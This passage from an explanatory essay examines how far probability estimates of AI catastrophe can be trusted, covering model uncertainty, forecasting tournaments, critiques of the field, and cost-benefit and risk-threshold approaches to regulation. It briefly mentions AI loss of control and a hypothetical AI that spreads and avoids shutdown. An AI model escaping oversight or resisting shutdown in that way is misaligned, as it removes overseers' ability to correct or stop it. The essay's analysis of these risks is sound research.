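| Cambridge centre | Several methods, with attention to systemic weakness | Global and existential catastrophe | No single probability |
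| GCRI | Fault trees and decision analysis | Global and existential catastrophe | Put numbers on the risk when they could affect a decision |
| RAND, 2025 | Three detailed scenarios | Extinction only | Very hard to cause, but possible |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Review of evidence by a large panel | Loss of control | Beyond the systems reviewed; experts disagree about future ones |

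The groups agree on more than the table shows. All of them consider catastrophic risk from AI worth studying, though their evidence about it is weak. Ord and RAND both doubt that a nuclear war with today's arsenals would kill everyone. The groups also broadly support measures that work against several dangers. Participants in the 2008 survey suggested preparing for whole categories of disaster and making society more resilient, and the Cambridge researchers and Vermeer later made similar suggestions.

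Most of the apparent conflict between Ord and RAND probably comes from their different definitions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI, and a 5% chance that such a loss ends in extinction. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 10%, as Ord estimated, while the risk of extinction is 0.5%. RAND's staff differ in the same way. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two RAND researchers stress human resilience and doubt that AI is currently an irreversible threat. Two others disagree, and one of them, Boudreaux, counts a future in which people survive but no longer do anything meaningful as an existential catastrophe.

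The International AI Safety Report divides the risks differently again. Its chapter on loss of control covers systems that actively escape oversight, but not gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions. The report discusses similar problems under human autonomy. Ord mentioned gradual loss of control as a threat, but it is unclear whether he included it in his 1 in 10 estimate.

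Whether researchers give an overall probability depends on their method. Those who ask people for an overall opinion always get a figure, but those who examine a mechanism find steps for which they have no probability. RAND, GCRI and the International AI Safety Report all give no total for this reason. The missing total is not evidence that these researchers think the risk is small.

The effect of funding and shared outlook is harder to measure. Beard and Hobson write that the field grew out of a group of transhumanists, who hoped to improve humanity through technology and feared that uncontrolled AI would ruin that future. Effective altruism later supplied much of the field's money and many of its researchers. Beard and Hobson think this history still shows in the field's arguably disproportionate attention to AI and biotechnology, and in its preference for Bayesian reasoning, which makes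 it natural to assign a probability to an event that has never happened. Cremer and Kemp criticise the same outlook more sharply.

A shared interest in advanced technology might explain the 5% figure from 2008, but money from effective altruists can't, because the movement hardly existed then. A common background doesn't lead everyone to the same method, though. The Cambridge centre belongs to the same field but generally avoids ranking dangers by a single number.

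The groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom worked at the same institute as Ord. Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh were both informal reviewers of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and also co-chairs the United Nations panel, so the two groups' reports are not independent of each other. In 2023 he signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The International AI Safety Report had many other contributors and also describes the sceptics' position, so his views did not necessarily determine its conclusions.

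## How far can the probabilities be trusted?

Surveys, fault trees and risk models each have their own weaknesses, but they also share some. Any of them can depend on an unnoticed mistake. When a probability is small, decades without a disaster are weak evidence that it was right. The estimates also reflect the assumptions and values of the people who make them.

### When the argument may be wrong

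Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster only if the physicists' reasoning is sound. If they have made a mistake, the chance could be much higher. This kind of doubt is usually called model uncertainty.

Call the disaster D, a sound argument S and a flawed argument F. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the disaster can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

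P(D) = P(D and S) + P(D and F)

Writing each part as a product of conditional probabilities gives

P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(F) × P(D | F)

The physicists have estimated only P(D | S). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(D) = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Even an argument that the disaster is impossible would remove only the first term.

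The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

A probability estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in its theory, model or calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. If the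 theory, model and calculation each have a 1% chance of failing, the argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

Particle colliders provide a real test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but the calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

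After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument for its safety didn't allow for the anthropic shadow, the fact that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. People who reject the anthropic shadow might not consider this a flaw. Their correction lowered the bound to one in a trillion per year, an example of how a safety argument can be flawed without the danger being real.

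The main worry about CERN's Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays should then already have made equally dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Backup arguments like these help a great deal when they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

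Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had made a case for such a low figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small has no practical effect on the total risk, because the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

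The formula is beyond dispute, but P(D | F), the probability of disaster if there is a flaw, is little more than a guess. An error in a proof that dropping a pencil is safe gives us no reason to think that dropping it is dangerous. The thousandfold increase in the example depends on assuming that P(D | F) is one in a thousand. If it were one in a billion, there would be no increase.

Most estimates for AI are far above one in a billion, so model uncertainty can move them in either direction. If there is a 30% chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall figure falls to 3.8%. If the risk in that case is 20%, the figure rises to 9.5%. The formula more predictably raises very low estimates, such as the superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction by AI by 2030. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning is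 badly wrong, with a 1% risk in that case, would make that figure about eleven times higher. A careful forecaster will already have allowed for such errors, but readers usually can't tell whether a forecaster has done so.

### How long a check would take

The Large Hadron Collider has run for years without causing a catastrophe, but that record barely helps distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. Much larger probabilities are also hard to check.

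Suppose one forecaster gives each of many possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. When a disaster doesn't happen, the first forecaster had given that result a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.999. The evidence favours the second, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. For independent non-events the factors multiply, so the number n needed to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1 is given by

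(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 330

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. It would take about 330 years without a disaster to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour the first by 10 to 1, cancelling out about 250 of those years. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% by the same standard would take about 3,300 years without a disaster. A forecast of extinction by 2100 provides only one outcome to check.

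Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar point about forecasters' records in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score.

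That number is so large partly because their two forecasters predict different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, about 1,000 of them with a true chance below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the conclusion holds in practice, and a forecaster could greatly overestimate rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to show it. Forecasters' records on ordinary questions haven't helped either, since their accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

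Experiments show that people can give small probabilities too little weight or too much. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes a laboratory study in which many people bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. Before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, chemical firms thought such an accident too unlikely to plan for. But people tend to give an unlikely event too much weight once they are asked to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023). A survey about extinction may therefore raise respondents' estimates of its probability.

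People also have trouble comparing one small probability with another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chances of a serious accident at a chemical plant, and concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with other risks, to judge how safe a plant is. Showing the public example odds can shift their answers about AI by a factor of close to a million. Skilled forecasters may do better, but Morris considers it an open question whether they can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Karger, the Institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

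### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on estimates of existential risk from AI, but not to forecasting as research or to its use by companies. They argue that a government must give people a justification when it limits their freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, and that no forecaster can supply one.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, which is a set of similar cases. Insurers have one for car accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI risk, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control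 of it.

Deducing a probability requires a reliable theory, which astronomers have for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control it.

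That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants' written reasons contained speculation instead of quantitative models. For example, some suggested that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Grey and Segerie, who take the danger seriously, agree that there is no standard method for calculating such a probability.

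Putting guesses into a model can make them look more solid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and uses them to study how much society should pay to avoid one. Its authors knew of no expert estimates for the components, so they made rough guesses to match overall figures listed on a campaign group's website. They openly say that these are guesses and decline to make predictions, but someone who quotes only the results could easily miss this.

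Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. These are plausible reasons for bias, though they don't show how large it is. Their argument about scoring is weaker. They expect unsure forecasters to report the higher end of the plausible range, because a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of that range, which is the right figure for anyone who needs a single probability.

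### Replies

One reply is that nobody can make policy without forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA of the danger. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is also an option, decision-makers have to use rough and disputed probabilities. Karger similarly argues that officials who debate AI already assume some level of risk, and that stating a figure lets others see and challenge that assumption.

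Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that they make forecasts too. They recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. These claims express probabilities in words, which can hide disagreement. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance" of success. Kennedy was encouraged, but the general who wrote their report later said the phrase had meant "not too good".

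In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) tested how much information forecasts lose when they use words instead of numbers. They rounded 764,448 numerical forecasts about world politics to match the verbal categories that US intelligence agencies use. With the seven categories introduced in 2015, from "remote" to "almost certain", the forecasts became less accurate on 72% of the questions. The average loss was only 1–2%, though it was larger for superforecasters. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

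These results support the use of numbers in general, but they do not show that people can judge tiny probabilities. The average forecast was for an event 72 days away. The lowest of the seven categories covered probabilities up to 5%, and replacing every forecast in it with a single middle value made many of them more accurate, because forecasters had been too confident. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people can tell 1% from 0.1%. It also suggests that forecasters sometimes put the chance of unlikely events too low, the opposite of the bias Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

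Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. The inconsistency would have been impossible to spot if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead.

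Even a wide range of estimates can be informative. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 35% to 95%. Obama wondered whether the numbers disguised uncertainty, but he also asked why they differed. The CIA's deputy director, who had said 60%, explained that the agencies' mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests reporting ranges directly, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%. Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 10% for an AI catastrophe would rule out one in a billion. A narrow range isn't necessarily better. The language models that Kauk questioned agreed, but probably because they had learned from much the same text.

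Changes in a forecast over time can be useful too. Hickman notes that the Metaculus forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. But forecasters could react to troop movements and diplomatic news, and the question was settled within months. A rise in estimates of extinction by 2100 might reflect new evidence or just a change of mood.

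Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds despite these replies. Nobody has validated a method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a forecaster's good record on elections is weak evidence that they can estimate it well. A survey average published without reasons deserves little weight. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for explaining its process, and Karger concedes that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people they don't know.

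Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that the risk is low or that governments should leave AI development unrestricted. A reader of their essay objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that a policy should work in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence about the danger, and people who never agreed to the risk also have interests at stake.

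Later results bear on two of their recommendations. They advised anyone who did use the tournament's figures to trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, but the experts later proved less wrong about AI progress. They also recommended forecasting milestones in AI instead of extinction. Forecasters have done badly at that too, but at least their errors became clear within a few years.

### Whose estimates, and whose values?

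Because evidence is scarce, estimates depend heavily on people's priors, so it matters who makes the estimates. Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risk, while working at the field's Oxford and Cambridge centres. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. This approach combines the hope that technology will create beings better than humans, the view that morality means maximising total well-being, and the belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

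Few people share this outlook. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second of these views. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from a few very rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

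Cremer and Kemp think these values affect the numbers through the definition of existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that standard, extinction in a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, but so would a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress. Later definitions refer more neutrally to humanity's "potential", but Cremer and Kemp argue that this only hides the values, because someone still has to decide what that potential is.

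Cremer and Kemp also criticise how researchers choose which dangers to study. Researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone will favour speculative dangers, because they can't rule out mechanisms that nobody understands. Cremer and Kemp think this is why AI often ranks above climate change, for which there is much more data. The model-uncertainty formula can have the same effect, since it raises the risk estimate most where people know the least. Cremer and Kemp also complain that Ord's estimate for AI relied on a questionable survey of researchers, and that journalists repeatedly reported his one-in-six figure as the chance of extinction.

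High estimates can also be dangerous, because governments have often used emergencies to expand their powers. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with cameras and microphones to stop individuals from using a world-destroying technology. Cremer and Kemp fear that a small group's estimates could help justify such measures. They want citizens' assemblies to judge policy proposals, and researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

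Defenders of the field reply that people who care most about the far future naturally work on existential risk, just as people with other priorities work on other problems. They say that dominating one small area of research doesn't give these people control of policy, which many other groups also influence. Some add that democracy is itself biased against future generations, who can't vote. These replies answer part of the complaint about fairness, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate.

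The criticism about values applies strongly to estimates of existential catastrophe, but much less to forecasts of a tenth of humanity dying within five years, because forecasters with opposite moral views can agree on whether those deaths have occurred. Most of the newer panels use thresholds of this kind, so they have adopted part of what Cremer and Kemp proposed.

Their case for diversity is harder to assess. They cite research in which varied groups solved problems more accurately than uniform ones, even when the varied groups' individual members were less accurate. Including more people could change the figures. In the LEAP panel, for example, the public thought a major harm event much less likely than the experts did. But no outcome yet shows which group is closer to the truth, and a varied group can't make up for evidence that all its members lack.

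People who doubt the estimates can still disagree about policy. Cremer and Kemp distrust the numbers about as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but lean towards the opposite policy. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, while Cremer and Kemp fault Ord for recommending research into safe AI instead of measures to delay or stop development.

### What more data could fix

Some of these limits exist because nobody has yet done the work that could reduce them. Independent teams can repeat a calculation to find arithmetic errors. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team should try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two should criticize each other's work over several rounds. If a model predicts small accidents as well as large ones, researchers can check its predictions for the small ones.

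Researchers can also measure how well people handle tiny probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed testing top forecasters in simulated worlds where the true chances are known, and asking whether a risk is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. If forecasters gave "0.1%" for every very unlikely event, analysts would at least know not to treat such answers as measurements.

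Evidence about AI itself could change minds as well. Karger reports that the sceptics in the Institute's adversarial collaboration would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found that an AI system could spread and avoid being shut down. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at only about 1%, so they didn't expect to change their estimate.

Other limits would remain no matter how much data researchers collected. Extinction by 2100 will either happen or not, and that single outcome can't show whether 1% or 10% was the better forecast. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, because a wider model built to do so could also be wrong. And no measurement could settle whether a peaceful world that had given up on new technology would count as an existential catastrophe.

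The risk from AI "without precautions" is also unclear. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. An estimate of AI risk has to assume some amount of safety work, and publishing the estimate may change that amount.

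## How can decisions be made on such uncertain estimates?

A government can decide on a safety rule without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe. It only has to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which the rule pays for itself. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and a rule would cut its probability by a fifth. If the probability without the rule is p, the expected loss that the rule prevents is

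p × 1/5 × $10 trillion = p × $2 trillion

If the rule costs $50 billion, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is above 2.5%. At $1 billion, that threshold falls to 0.05%.

| Probability without the rule | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit at a cost of $50 billion | Net benefit at a cost of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.2 billion | −$49.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 billion | −$48 billion | $1 billion |
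| 1% | $20 billion | −$30 billion | $19 billion |
| 2.5% | $50 billion | 0 | $49 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $150 billion | $199 billion |

People whose estimates range from 0.1% to 10% will disagree about the expensive version of the rule but should all accept the cheap one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and AI experts gave 12%. If those figures applied here, the two groups would be on opposite sides of the first break-even point and far above the second. (They are only an illustration, because the death of a tenth of humanity would cost much more than $10 trillion.)

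The effect of the rule is often as uncertain as the danger. If the rule cut the probability by a fiftieth instead of a fifth, the break-even points would rise to 25% and 0.5%. The cost is uncertain too, because it should include any benefits of AI that the rule delays.

Expected loss is proportional to probability, so someone who considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely should use their mean, about 5%, and adopt the $50 billion rule. Using the geometric mean, 1%, would give the wrong answer.

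### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

This arithmetic gives strange results when the possible loss is human extinction. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a $50 billion rule that cuts the risk of extinction by a fifth is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 320,000. Including ten quadrillion people who might live in the future lowers the break-even risk to 1 in 400 billion.

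Hardly anyone could be confident that the risk is lower than that, so the rule would always pass, as would many rival policies, including some that contradict it. An opponent could argue that the rule might let a more reckless country take the lead and raise the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The decision would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody knows how to measure either.

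Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the stranger keeps raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain benefit, a view called fanaticism. Their best argument starts with a policy that is certain to save a thousand lives. A policy with a 99% chance of saving ten times as many seems better. Reducing that chance by 1% of its value to save ten times as many again seems better still. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of success is about two in a billion. If each policy is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have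 shown that anyone who rejects this conclusion must either refuse a trade that looks good or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The simplest approach is to ignore very small probabilities, but small risks can add up. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating chances below 1 in 10,000 as zero. A government that did so could ignore a thousand separate dangers at 1 in 20,000 each, even though together they have about a 5% chance of producing at least one disaster. It could also dismiss any risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the threshold.

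Another response is to set an upper limit on value, so that saving a trillion lives counts for only slightly more than saving a billion. This blocks the argument at one of its later steps, but it sometimes means refusing an enormous gain to avoid a slight risk.

A more practical objection is that estimates in this range are mostly noise. Suppose an analyst compares a hundred speculative dangers, each with a true probability of one in a trillion, and the estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand either way. The danger at the top of the list will be estimated at about one in a billion because its probability was overestimated the most. A policy of funding whatever has the highest expected value would then favor the dangers with the worst estimates. Even someone who accepts fanaticism in principle therefore has a good reason to distrust the calculation.

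Governments can mostly avoid the dispute over very small probabilities, because their choices about AI don't depend on them. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38%. A rule that cut this risk by a fifth would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing extinction, which is more than Buffon would have ignored. The dispute matters more to an individual donor, because a grant that cut the same risk by a millionth would have only about a four in a billion chance of changing the outcome.

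### Precaution and ranges of probability

Advocates of precaution want governments to act before the evidence is complete. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version of this view, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under it, a government can't reject the $50 billion rule just because estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. But the government still has to decide whether the rule is cost-effective, which again depends on the break-even point.

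A stronger version requires developers to prove that their systems are safe before they proceed. This would favour the $50 billion rule and probably much stricter ones. The weakness of this version is that it can forbid both adopting the rule and rejecting it. If slower AI progress might delay a defence against pandemics, the government can't prove that the rule is safe either.

If "avoiding the worst" means choosing the option with the better worst case, a government would reject the rule, because the rule makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. The worst case is a loss of $10 trillion without the rule, and $10 trillion plus the $50 billion already spent with it. It would reject every other imperfect safeguard for the same reason.

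Comparing expected losses over a range of probabilities avoids this result. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the highest expected loss without the rule is $1 trillion. The rule lowers the 10% to 8%, which reduces the highest expected loss to $850 billion, including the rule's $50 billion cost. A cautious government would adopt the rule and would pay up to $200 billion for it.

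This method doesn't require anyone to choose a single probability, but only the highest estimate in the range affects the answer. If the highest credible estimate were 2%, the figures would be $200 billion without the rule and $210 billion with it, and the same government would reject the rule. People who disagreed about the probability would instead disagree about which estimates to include in the range.

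### Policies that work in many futures

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND helped develop, is a method for deep uncertainty, where experts don't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Analysts test several policies against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. They also try to find the conditions under which each policy fails.

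Suppose the government has a third option, a staged rule. It spends $5 billion now on inspectors and legal powers, and brings in the full $50 billion rule only if warning signs appear. Acting late makes the rule less effective, so it cuts the probability by 15% instead of 20%.

| Policy | Probability is 0.1% | Probability is 10%, with warning signs | Probability is 10%, without warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
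| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full rule now | −$48 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Staged rule | −$5 billion | $95 billion | −$5 billion |

Here "tolerably well" could mean within $60 billion of the best result in each future. The full rule meets this standard in every future. Doing nothing fails in both dangerous futures, and the staged rule fails only when danger comes without warning. If the full rule achieved nothing because developers moved abroad, it would lose $50 billion and still meet the standard.

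An official who prefers the staged rule can now investigate whether a dangerous AI system would show warning signs in time. This question is more specific, and experts may be able to say more about it than about the overall probability. The method still depends on judgement. If the standard were $40 billion instead of $60 billion, no policy would meet it, and an analyst who left out the dangerous futures would conclude that doing nothing was robust.

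### Paying for information first

The government could also study the danger before deciding. Suppose it thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely. If it adopts the $50 billion rule now, the expected net benefit is $51 billion. If a perfect study revealed the true figure first, the government would adopt the rule only if that figure was 10%, for an expected net benefit of half of $150 billion, or $75 billion. The perfect study is therefore worth up to $24 billion.

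Real studies can be wrong, so they are worth much less. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $4 billion. One that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result the estimate would be about 3%, still above the break-even point, and the government would adopt the rule anyway. If the rule cost only $1 billion, no study of the probability would be worth paying for, because the rule would be worth adopting at either probability. These calculations apply Baum's advice to quantify a risk only when the number could affect a decision.

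The losses from waiting for a study's results can exceed the price of the study. If a tenth of the danger fell in the waiting period, the government would do better to adopt the rule immediately than to wait for the 80% study, even if the study were free. It may be best to adopt the rule and repeal it if later evidence is reassuring, provided most of the rule's cost comes in later years and repeal is politically realistic.

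### How other industries set risk thresholds

Officials can't repeat all this analysis every time a company releases a model. Many industries instead set risk thresholds in advance, and any activity that exceeds its threshold must stop or add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how these work. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flying. The British nuclear industry has two thresholds for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

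Between two such thresholds, operators usually have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than a break-even test. If the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe is 1%, the $50 billion rule prevents an expected loss of only $20 billion. Regulators would still require the rule if they counted a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it was more than three times the benefit.

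Regulators have three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk. They can look at the risks people already accept, for example by driving, weigh costs against benefits, or copy another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied other industries. Many agree on one in a million a year for the death of an individual, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

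The right level for a risk limit also depends on what the limit covers. American regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the sum of the earlier limits. If the limit for each AI model were 1 in 10,000, 50 models at that limit could together pose a risk of about 0.5%.

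### A proposal for AI companies

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies and regulators define risk thresholds but not rely on them alone. Companies already use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. These are easier to check than a level of risk but aren't tied to a specific one. The researchers propose choosing an acceptable level of risk first, then using a risk model to find the capability at which a system would exceed it.

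For example, a company might decide that no AI system may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. According to its risk model, a system that can guide a novice through a certain laboratory task would raise that chance by 1 in 2,000 without safeguards and by 1 in 20,000 with them. The company then makes that task its capability threshold and requires the safeguards on any system that passes a test of it.

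Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It also lets a company treat different dangers consistently, since a limit on expected deaths can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different assessors estimate different steps, so that no one person can easily steer the overall estimate.

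Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to "inform", not "determine", decisions. Crossing one might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This is sensible, but it weakens the main advantage of committing in advance, because a company that may weigh other considerations can again find reasons to go ahead.

Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter process in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits that society sets before certifying an AI system. In the five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, regulators combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for AI, because developers train neural networks instead of designing their internal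 logic, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice describes how. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the code commit to model and estimate each systemic risk, set criteria for an acceptable risk, and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

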